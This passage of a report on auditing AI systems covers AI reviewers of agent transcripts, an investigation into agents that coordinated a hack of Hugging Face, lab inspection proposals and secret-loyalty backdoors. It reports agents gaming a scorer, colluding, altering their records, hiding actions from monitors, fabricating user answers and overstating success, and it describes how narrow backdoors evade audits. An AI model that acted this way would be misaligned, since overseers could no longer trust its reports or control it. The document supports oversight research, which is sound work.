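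The false-positive rate probably also varies between settings. A threshold that flags 5% of innocent runs on METR's tasks might flag 2% or 10% of innocent runs by a bank's agents. Comparing the same reviewer's results month by month avoids part of the problem, since a constant error cancels out. But if the company changes its agents or gives them different work, the error may change too.

There is a cheaper solution, which is to have people check a random sample of the flags. In the example, 1,000 flagged transcripts would contain about 16 real violations. The company can then estimate

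*p* = share flagged × share of flags confirmed / *s* = 5.075% × 1.6% / 80% ≈ 0.1%.

Allowing for chance, 16 confirmed cases imply a violation rate of roughly 0.06% to 0.16%. That is precise enough for many purposes, and it takes about 170 hours of reading instead of 8,500. People reading 1,000 transcripts chosen from all million runs would expect to find just one violation.

This method doesn't require *f*, but it does require the detection rate. If the reviewer really catches only 40% of violations, the true figure is 0.2%, not 0.1%. The people checking must also be accurate. If they confirmed just 1% of the false alarms, they would report about 26 violations instead of 16.

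AI review is therefore suitable for estimating how common violations are, even rare ones, as long as people check some of the flagged cases and the reviewer can detect that kind of violation.

### Coding sessions from real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) made an estimate of this sort for the research group Transluce, using 8,600 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission.

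The judge follows detailed written instructions, which *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reproduces in full. To detect exaggeration, the judge lists everything the agent told the user about the state of the work, then looks for evidence behind each claim. For example, if the agent said all tests had passed, the transcript should show the agent running them. The judge ignores claims that the agent qualified honestly, and it marks a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

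In one severe case, an agent had to ask a user sixteen questions about how a product should work. The tool it used to ask them was broken and returned only empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

The Transluce team tried hard to avoid false alarms. They ran the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases that the judge called severe, and rewrote the instructions where the judge had made mistakes. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue as strongly as possible that each accused agent had done nothing wrong, then decide whether the accusation should stand. Claude Opus 5, which had refused to review transcripts for Hall and Thompson, was the final judge.

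| Sessions | Severe weakening of checks | Severe exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These are shares of sessions flagged, so the SWE-chat figures could include false alarms. The judge flagged at most one of the 3,671 Transluce sessions for weakened checks, so its false-positive rate on them is very unlikely to have been above about 0.15%. If it was equally accurate on SWE-chat, nearly all of the 1.9% flagged there had real weakened checks, but the public sessions may have been messier and harder to judge. Zhang also warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on different sessions.

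Results like these depend on what counts as a violation. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. It gives the example of coding agents that found information about later versions of a program in the project's history. METR counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. In Zhang's study, the judge assesses whether a reasonable user would be misled. An agreement that limited "cheating" to 1% of runs would be useless unless it also defined the term and specified the reviewer's instructions.

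### Misuse by customers

AI developers also read their customers' conversations to find people who use a model for fraud, hacking or weapons work. The arithmetic is the same as for agents, but the evidence is harder to interpret because whether a request is a violation depends on what the customer intends. An attacker and a website's owner might both ask a model to find weaknesses in the site, and the two transcripts could be identical.

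It helps to judge whole accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose a reviewer detects only 30% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and the company investigates any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If the flags were independent, the company would investigate 96% of accounts whose conversations were all malicious and only 0.1% of innocent accounts.

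In practice, flags aren't independent of each other. An honest security researcher might trigger the reviewer every day, while a criminal can mix a few bad requests with ordinary ones or spread them over many accounts. A person still has to look at the account before the company closes it, and may need to ask the customer for an explanation.

Developers publish threat reports about misuse they have caught. Readers can learn about criminals' methods from these reports, but they can't tell how common misuse is. For that, the company would also have to publish how many accounts it reviewed, how many it flagged, how many of the flags were correct and how much misuse its reviewers typically miss. If one company reports 50 cases and another reports 500, the second may have more criminals among its customers or may just be better at finding them.

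An outside verifier could measure the detection rate by opening test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and counting how many the company notices. Criminals who have learned to avoid detection would be caught less often than these test accounts, so the result would be an upper limit on the detection rate for real misuse. None of this covers people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no developer can see their conversations.

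### Incidents caused by agents

Public reports of harm caused by agents have the same weakness as threat reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many runs they came from, so they can't provide a base rate, but they are a good source of test cases for a reviewer.

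Companies have far more information than the public. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got around monitors and safeguards, mostly in unpublished results. OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. An inspectorate that saw only disclosed cases could not tell whether they were typical.

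*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that to find the cause of an incident, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Suppose an agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger. It may have misunderstood the customer, or it may have followed an instruction that the stranger hid in a web page. The agent's reasoning and browsing history could show which happened, but public incident databases usually leave out such records because they are sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request, and an AI reviewer would need the same access.

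Agents may also interfere with the records. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) reports that agents successfully disguised commands as other commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, outside experts found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. A reviewer can't flag actions that never reach it, and its measured error rates don't include them.

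A detection rate measured today may not last. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% while violations stay just as common, a company that still assumes 80% will report that it has halved them.

In the model, even rare audits can deter misbehaviour if the agent can't destroy the evidence or find out in advance which runs the auditor will examine. If the agent can erase evidence, more auditing isn't enough, and the developer has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. Gans and Holden suggest giving the agent credit for stopping, for example. The developer could also store the logs on a separate machine where the agent can't alter them.

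## A field test: AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

METR's tests used transcripts that people had already labelled. In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to rely on AI auditors to understand a real incident. Nobody had a list of right answers to check the auditors' findings against, and the agents under investigation had altered some of the records.

The incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those answers, because OpenAI's automated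 scorer never read transcripts. But they believed it would read theirs and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They broke into its servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents two days later.

### How three people investigated 1,300 transcripts

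*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry that took six days over three visits to OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI gave them the roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

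The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. It cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI covered with free credit. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't question because OpenAI had deactivated it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking hindered the investigation until OpenAI provided a version without them. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it tried to analyse its own logs with commercial models, according to the programmer Simon Willison. An inspectorate that relied on commercial models would therefore need the developers' permission to investigate a hack.

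The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. In one, they checked whether any agent had thought of warning a human. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others. It could direct further agents to read whole transcripts and answer questions about them. It then wrote a report with its conclusions and best examples, and the investigators traced some of these back to the original records.

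This search produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anybody. The figure of about 700 attackers came from another search. Wijk and colleagues don't give error rates for either search, but the missing rates matter less for the attacker count because there were so many attackers. If the search caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents, the true number would be about 750. The finding that hardly any agents thought of warning a human is less certain, because missing even a few cases would change it.

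### Mistakes by the AI analysts

Some of the analysts' errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early version of a chart. Another compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences it had made up.

Even the analysts' correct work was hard to use, because they wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and didn't always emphasise the most important findings. At three minutes a page, one person would need 50 hours to read a thousand pages, without checking any claims against the transcripts. The investigators therefore had to take much of the analysis on trust. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation" ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output). He had asked the analysts to set out their evidence clearly enough for a person to check, but they still left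 out key details and were often overconfident.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem. It said the agent had approval from "the board" and may have thought the project's owner approved too.

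The agents were using the message board to plan the attack. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

A model that summarises a transcript tends to repeat the agent's excuses, perhaps because the transcript contains the agent's own reasons for what it did. If so, findings about motives are especially vulnerable to this error. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that had joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. It reported that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They also worried that the analysts had made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

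The wording of a search could also change its result. A narrow search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, and gave a figure of around 50%.

Wijk and colleagues say that different instructions could have reduced many of these problems, and that refining their instructions during the inquiry helped somewhat. But they think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

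The investigators had no reliable protection against an analyst that deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and reading about so much cooperation might have made it more likely to cover for them. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Spot checks work best on claims that an analyst has made, and a deceptive analyst could leave the worst passages out of its report, so nobody would know to look for them. The novelist Robin Sloan imagines a model that reads every message and reports that there is nothing to see. An analyst from another developer would have been less connected to the attackers, though it might have missed the same things.

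### Records that the agents had altered

Even an honest and careful analyst would have had to work with unreliable evidence, because at least 96 of the transcripts (7%) had altered records. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful alteration might leave no trace in the transcript. They think they would have seen some moderately sophisticated attempts if the agents had progressed to alterations that left no trace.

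The alterations took this long to discover partly because the analysts missed them. An early search for deception found none of them, and the investigators discovered them only when they followed up on that search. Even the later search designed to find altered records missed some, including those made by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably above 7%. A better analyst could have found more of the alterations, but only those that left traces.

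The agents wrote openly about their plans, which helped the investigators. As far as anyone could tell, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and didn't try to alter their written reasoning. Agents that wanted to fool human investigators would have had good reason to keep their plans out of it.

Other records were missing or doubtful. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had restarted. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had enough control of the system hosting it to change it fairly easily. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way. A continuous backup that the agents couldn't reach would have let the investigators find out for certain.

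The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. With help from the analysts, they found actions that revealed the time, such as asking the computer for the date, and used these to estimate when the others happened. They tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times.

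This part of the analysis is easier to trust because the investigators could check thousands of estimates against a right answer. They had no such check for the agents' motives.

### What OpenAI provided, and when

Some of the inquiry's weaknesses arose because the investigators didn't have most of the relevant transcripts until the last visit, not because of the quality of the analysts or the honesty of the records.

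| Visit | Material available | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later 285, and a partial copy of the message board. The full copy arrived late on the last day. | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full copy of the board | A better understanding of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
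| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full copy of the board | Discovery of the altered records, the main coordinator and the structure of the large joint projects |

AI was very useful for showing how much activity was missing from the transcripts. On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst look for the agents that wrote them. The analyst could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from 4% to 48%, but even 48% would mean that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

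OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, it ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board, similar to one the investigators had proposed. They repeated their test on the new set, and this time the analyst identified the likely source of 99 of the 100 messages. Allowing for parts missing from individual transcripts, they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

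The earlier gaps had led to misunderstandings. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators thought it was a stage of some large project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the main coordinator, which had organised hundreds of other agents. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the investigators would have missed this agent's role, however good their analysts were.

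The short visits also made it harder to check the analysts' work. While writing up one case away from OpenAI's offices, the investigators noticed that the analyst hadn't made clear whether an agent had gone through with a risky experiment, and they could no longer look at the transcript.

OpenAI also set the dates of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the attack and the agents' behaviour. Six were very similar to questions in an earlier post by the investigators. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as covering only a small part of the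 episode.

The end date mattered because the agents' activity continued after it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says she learned from OpenAI's report that agents running on a different model found the old message board on 19 July. These agents built on the earlier work and eventually did something the first group had tried and failed to do.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argued that the investigators weren't truly independent because they relied on OpenAI for data, computing power and any future invitation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators also made changes in response to OpenAI's feedback on the report's emphasis and tone.

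The investigators had addressed much of this in the report. They took no payment apart from the free credit and said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They had also considered that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, which influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

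This is a reasonable defence of what they published, but a weaker answer to the complaint about scope, because investigators who could choose their own dates and pursue any question might have found something worse. However, the newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make this much detail public. Without its cooperation, there might have been no outside inquiry.

### What AI made possible

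Albergotti sees the inquiry as a test of using AI to counter AI, and thinks AI fell short. He is right that the AI analysts were unreliable, but people could not have done the job without AI in the time available. He estimates that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 novels. At ten hours a novel, that is about 50 years of full-time reading. Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days would have read about 22 novels' worth.

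Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They could have read a few transcripts closely, and would probably have understood those better than the AI analysts did, but they would have had little chance of counting the attackers or following projects that involved hundreds of agents.

People still had to direct the work. Sloan argues that having a model read documents for you answers your questions, but reading them yourself also gives you new ones. When the investigators asked one AI analyst to look for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims were wrong. In a later test on a different incident, AI investigators worked without human guidance, and the best one averaged 51.5% on a combined score for its findings and summary, according to *How good are slop vestigators*.

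Better AI analysts may not make the next investigation easier. Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them. In this incident, the agents mostly reasoned in ordinary language and weren't generally much more capable than people, and he had no strong reason to think the AI analysts would sabotage the investigation. He thinks these advantages probably won't last.

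## Checking how companies do AI research, and harms beyond the company

The Hugging Face investigators had to explain one incident. Other dangers come from a company's everyday practices, such as letting AI run its research with little supervision or leaving a bad test result out of a report. A company can do either without any of its models misbehaving, so an auditor has to read the company's records and talk to its staff to find these practices.

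### Limits on research done by AI

Governments might want to limit the use of AI in AI research, because better models speed up the research that produces still better models, and people may lose the ability to oversee that research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies.

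AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to get this evidence through "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could visit laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read (but not change) the company's communications, work logs, code and computing records. Much of this material already exists. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data.

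The inspectors in this plan are people, though they might direct AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Dan Hendrycks suggested the idea behind the plan, but in 2025 he and his co-authors had preferred AI inspectors, partly because people may leak secrets. AI Frontiers treats leaks as a smaller concern, arguing that rival states can already steal most of these secrets.

The table lists some rules that inspectors could enforce, according to AI Frontiers. An AI auditor could do much of the searching, but people would still have to answer a question about each rule.

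| Possible rule | What an AI auditor could do | What people would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not start training runs by itself | Match every run in the job logs to a person's approval | Whether somebody who approves 200 runs a day is really deciding |
| Agents may work alone only for a limited time | Measure the time between human messages in each transcript | Whether a message that just says "continue" restarts the clock |
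| AI may not do research that makes models more capable | Read the code and plans behind each computing job | Whether an experiment is for safety, capability or both |
| Developers may train finished models further only in permitted subjects | Sort the training examples by subject | Whether practice in a permitted subject also improves forbidden skills |

AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing. A company could respond by splitting a large experiment into hundreds of small jobs. An AI auditor could read the small jobs too, and might notice that they use the same code.

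AI Frontiers calls detecting forbidden training "largely trivial" for human inspectors, but doesn't test this against a company that wants to cheat. Researchers could agree on a forbidden project in person and run it on computers elsewhere. The company's records would then be genuine and contain no violation. The plan relies on chip tracking to find such projects, which works much better for large sites than for small ones. An AI auditor could also look for gaps, such as a senior researcher whose logged work suddenly falls by half. Somebody would still have to talk to her to learn whether she has joined a secret project or has an innocent reason, such as a new baby.

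### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, presents a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. A rule on AI research might use such a measure.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involvement. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

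Anthropic had its own models rate its AI R&D work from internal records, including Slack messages, so Claude was judging how much of the work Claude had done. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method.

A constant bias probably doesn't explain the rise. If half of February's work was at AL3 and the rating model wrongly rated a tenth of that half as AL4, February's figure would have been at least 5%, not under 1%. But the bias could have changed, for example if a newer Claude rated the later work or if staff began to give Claude more credit in their messages.

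The figure also depends on how the company counts work. If Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks, but those tasks take up a tenth of the hours, its share is 26% by task and 10% by time. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Two companies that weighted those tasks differently could report different shares for the same work.

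Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. To reproduce Anthropic's figure, an outsider would need the records, the list of tasks and their weights, the rating instructions, and the version of Claude that rated each month's work.

People could check the result by rating a random sample of tasks. If they rated 400 tasks and put 26% at AL4, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to rule out 1%. It would be harder to make sure the sample came from all of the company's work, including work that nobody wrote down.

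Even an accurate index would work poorly as a legal limit. A company that had to keep AL4 below 25% could have staff add a few instructions halfway through each task. Much of the work would then count as AL3, and the research would go almost as fast.

Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action in advance. In more than a billion decisions, it blocked over 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A second system read the agents' records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week reached a person. Like the threat reports on customers' misuse, these figures don't show how much the monitors missed.

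### An outside estimate of the pace

The share of research that AI does differs from the speed of that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure the speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training and computing data, the results of unreleased models and interviews with staff.

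METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. If both central estimates are right, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

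If a treaty barred companies from exceeding 1.5 times their earlier pace, METR's range after 11 weeks inside the company would still include both compliance and a serious violation.

An auditor that could test only public models would know even less. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's comparable estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

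Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the strongest internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing.

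Researchers also disagree about how to convert productivity into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that about fivefold would be enough, if productivity means how fast each person works. A true twelvefold gain would therefore violate a ban on doubling the pace of progress under Redwood's estimate, but not under Anthropic's. An AI auditor could not determine which estimate to use by surveying employees, even if it surveyed all of them every week.

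Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what is accelerating Anthropic's AI development would show other companies how to go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. The public can't see that evidence, so it still has to trust METR's judgement about it.

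### Security lapses and concealed test results

Security rules are easier to check than rules on pace, because computers record much of the relevant activity. If only 50 people may open the files that contain a model, an AI auditor can compare the approved list with the access logs every hour. It can also look for missing software updates and unsafe settings.

The company's own administrators could alter these logs or leave a computer off the list of systems to inspect. An intruder with enough access could delete the evidence of a break-in. Copies of the logs held outside the company would help with both problems, but not with an authorised employee who photographs a screen, because the access log would show only that she opened a file she was allowed to open.

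Concealed test results leave different records: the original scores, the transcripts, and drafts of the company's report. The company controls all of them. However, a large test uses computing time, which is recorded in the job logs, so an auditor could compare those logs with the published results and ask about any test whose results are missing.

This would also reveal companies that repeat a test until they get the answer they want. If a dangerous model passes a capability test 60% of the time, a company that runs the test five times has a 92% chance of at least one failure. It could then publish that failure as evidence that the model is safe. The published score would be genuine, so an auditor could detect the deception only by finding the four unpublished results.

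METR has compared Anthropic's public account with private data, but it didn't show that anyone had concealed a result. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

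An AI auditor could find every difference between the public and private versions of a report. Deciding whether a difference was deceptive is much harder when the evidence can be read in several ways, which METR says was true of much of the redacted evidence.

### Models that secretly serve one person or group

A company, or a few people inside it, could train a model to serve a particular politician or executive while it appears to work normally for everyone else. Researchers call this a secret loyalty. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. They also trained the models to refuse when the act would benefit a different politician. The models showed the loyalty in about 70%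 of the conversations that met the conditions and in no more than 2.5% of those that didn't.

Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways. Without the politician's name, they detected no loyalty, even when their questioning drew on the kind of user who would trigger it. With the name, their best detection rate was 17%. The auditing tool Petri could barely distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it was given both the name and the trigger, and even then the difference wasn't always clear. This may be partly because the models didn't show the loyalty consistently. When Petri was given all the information, the three main models still showed it in only 40–50% of conversations.

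Trying every possible beneficiary quickly becomes expensive. With 1,000 people, 1,000 triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need to run 20 million conversations.

Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each conversation in random samples of 100 from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. When 12.5% of the dataset taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were real cases. When 3.125% did, one of the three top-rated conversations was real. The first sample would have contained about 12 or 13 real cases, so Haiku gave the top rating to roughly 40% of them and to about 2% of the innocent conversations. The samples are too small to give a reliable error rate, but they give some idea of when this method could work.

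With the diluted datasets, the models trained on examples of the loyalty about 48,000 times. If a company hid 48,000 such conversations among 10 million, about 9% of Haiku's flags would be correct at these error rates. A person who read 50 random flags would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one real case. Simpler faults can take far fewer examples. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. With 250 bad conversations among 10 million, a person who read 50 random flags would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one.

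The people who planted the loyalty might also control the training data and give the auditor a clean copy. The auditor would therefore have to confirm that the model was really trained on this data, for instance by repeating parts of the training. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to write examples that look harmless but still teach the loyalty.

### Harms across society

Some harms don't come from any one company's conduct. If thousands of employers each replace a few workers with AI, the AI developers' records won't show how many people lost their jobs, or whether those people would have kept them without AI.

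Researchers can at least track how exposed different jobs are to AI. Anthropic does this using a database of the tasks in about 800 American occupations, records of how people use Claude, and a score for each task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise.

Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (March 2026) reported the first results. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen slightly relative to others, but the increase was indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic's economists found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed hiring of people aged 22 to 25 for exposed jobs.

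An AI auditor could update these figures every week, but it couldn't easily separate AI's effect from that of interest rates or falling demand. Even if everyone agreed that AI had eliminated 200,000 jobs, no company would have broken a rule unless a government had set a limit and decided who was responsible for exceeding it.

Mass persuasion raises similar problems. An auditor could count the political messages that a company's models write, or find thousands of accounts that post similar text. It would be harder to show that these messages or posts changed anyone's vote. People also disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation, and a candidate who uses AI to write leaflets may be doing nothing wrong.

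An auditor could monitor concentration of power by tracking who owns the most chips and which governments depend on which companies. Deciding how much power is too much is a political judgment, and the government making it may be the one gaining power.

Governments can turn parts of these problems into rules that an auditor can check. They could ban secret loyalties, which Lamerton and Roger describe as a risk factor for AI-enabled coups, or require AI companies to disclose who pays for political messages. But unemployment could still rise, or power could become more concentrated, even if every company obeyed such rules.

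### Surveillance of staff

To check a company's conduct, auditors may need to read what its employees write to each other. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, a rival government's inspectors could read the messages of thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything, which could fairly be called mass surveillance. AI would make it more thorough, because an AI could read every message, while human inspectors would have time for only a small share.

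If 2,000 employees each send 100 messages a day and the auditor wrongly flags one message in 1,000, inspectors will receive 200 innocent messages a day, or 25 per employee over 250 working days. Some would be about illness, debts or a quarrel with a manager. AI Frontiers warns that states could bribe or coerce insiders to steal secrets, and such messages would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. Employees might also move sensitive conversations to private phones, where the auditor couldn't see them.

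AI Frontiers proposes read-only access and human review of the possible violations that AI finds. It discusses the risk to trade secrets but not to staff privacy. An agreement could set stricter limits. Inspectors could begin with job logs, code and computing records, which contain less personal information, and open messages only when those records are inconsistent. The AI could hide names until a person confirmed that there was something to investigate. The agreement could also exclude messages to doctors, lawyers and whistleblower hotlines, require a record of every search, and forbid governments to use the material for anything but the inspection.

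These limits would make it only slightly harder to check compliance with a rule about training runs or agents' working hours, because most of the evidence is in the computing records. But they would make concealed test results harder to investigate. The job logs may show that a result is missing, but the reason somebody left it out is more likely to be in a message.

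## Inspecting secrets without revealing them

An AI company's most valuable secrets are its models, training data and code. A verifier may need to read them to check whether the company has kept a rule, but the company has strong reasons to refuse. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Anyone who copies a model's weights (the parameters inside it) gets the trained model for almost nothing.

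The verifier may have secrets too. If a developer sees the questions in a safety test, it can train its model to give the right answers.

Suppose a treaty bans hidden switches that let a company turn off its safety monitor without leaving a record. Reading the company's code might settle whether it contains such a switch, but it would also show a rival how the company builds its models. The verifier needs a way to find out without seeing the code.

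### Mathematical proofs and trusted intermediaries

Cryptographers use zero-knowledge proofs to prove a claim without revealing the evidence. A standard example involves points connected by lines. The prover claims to have coloured every point with one of three colours so that no line connects two points of the same colour, and wants to keep the colouring secret.

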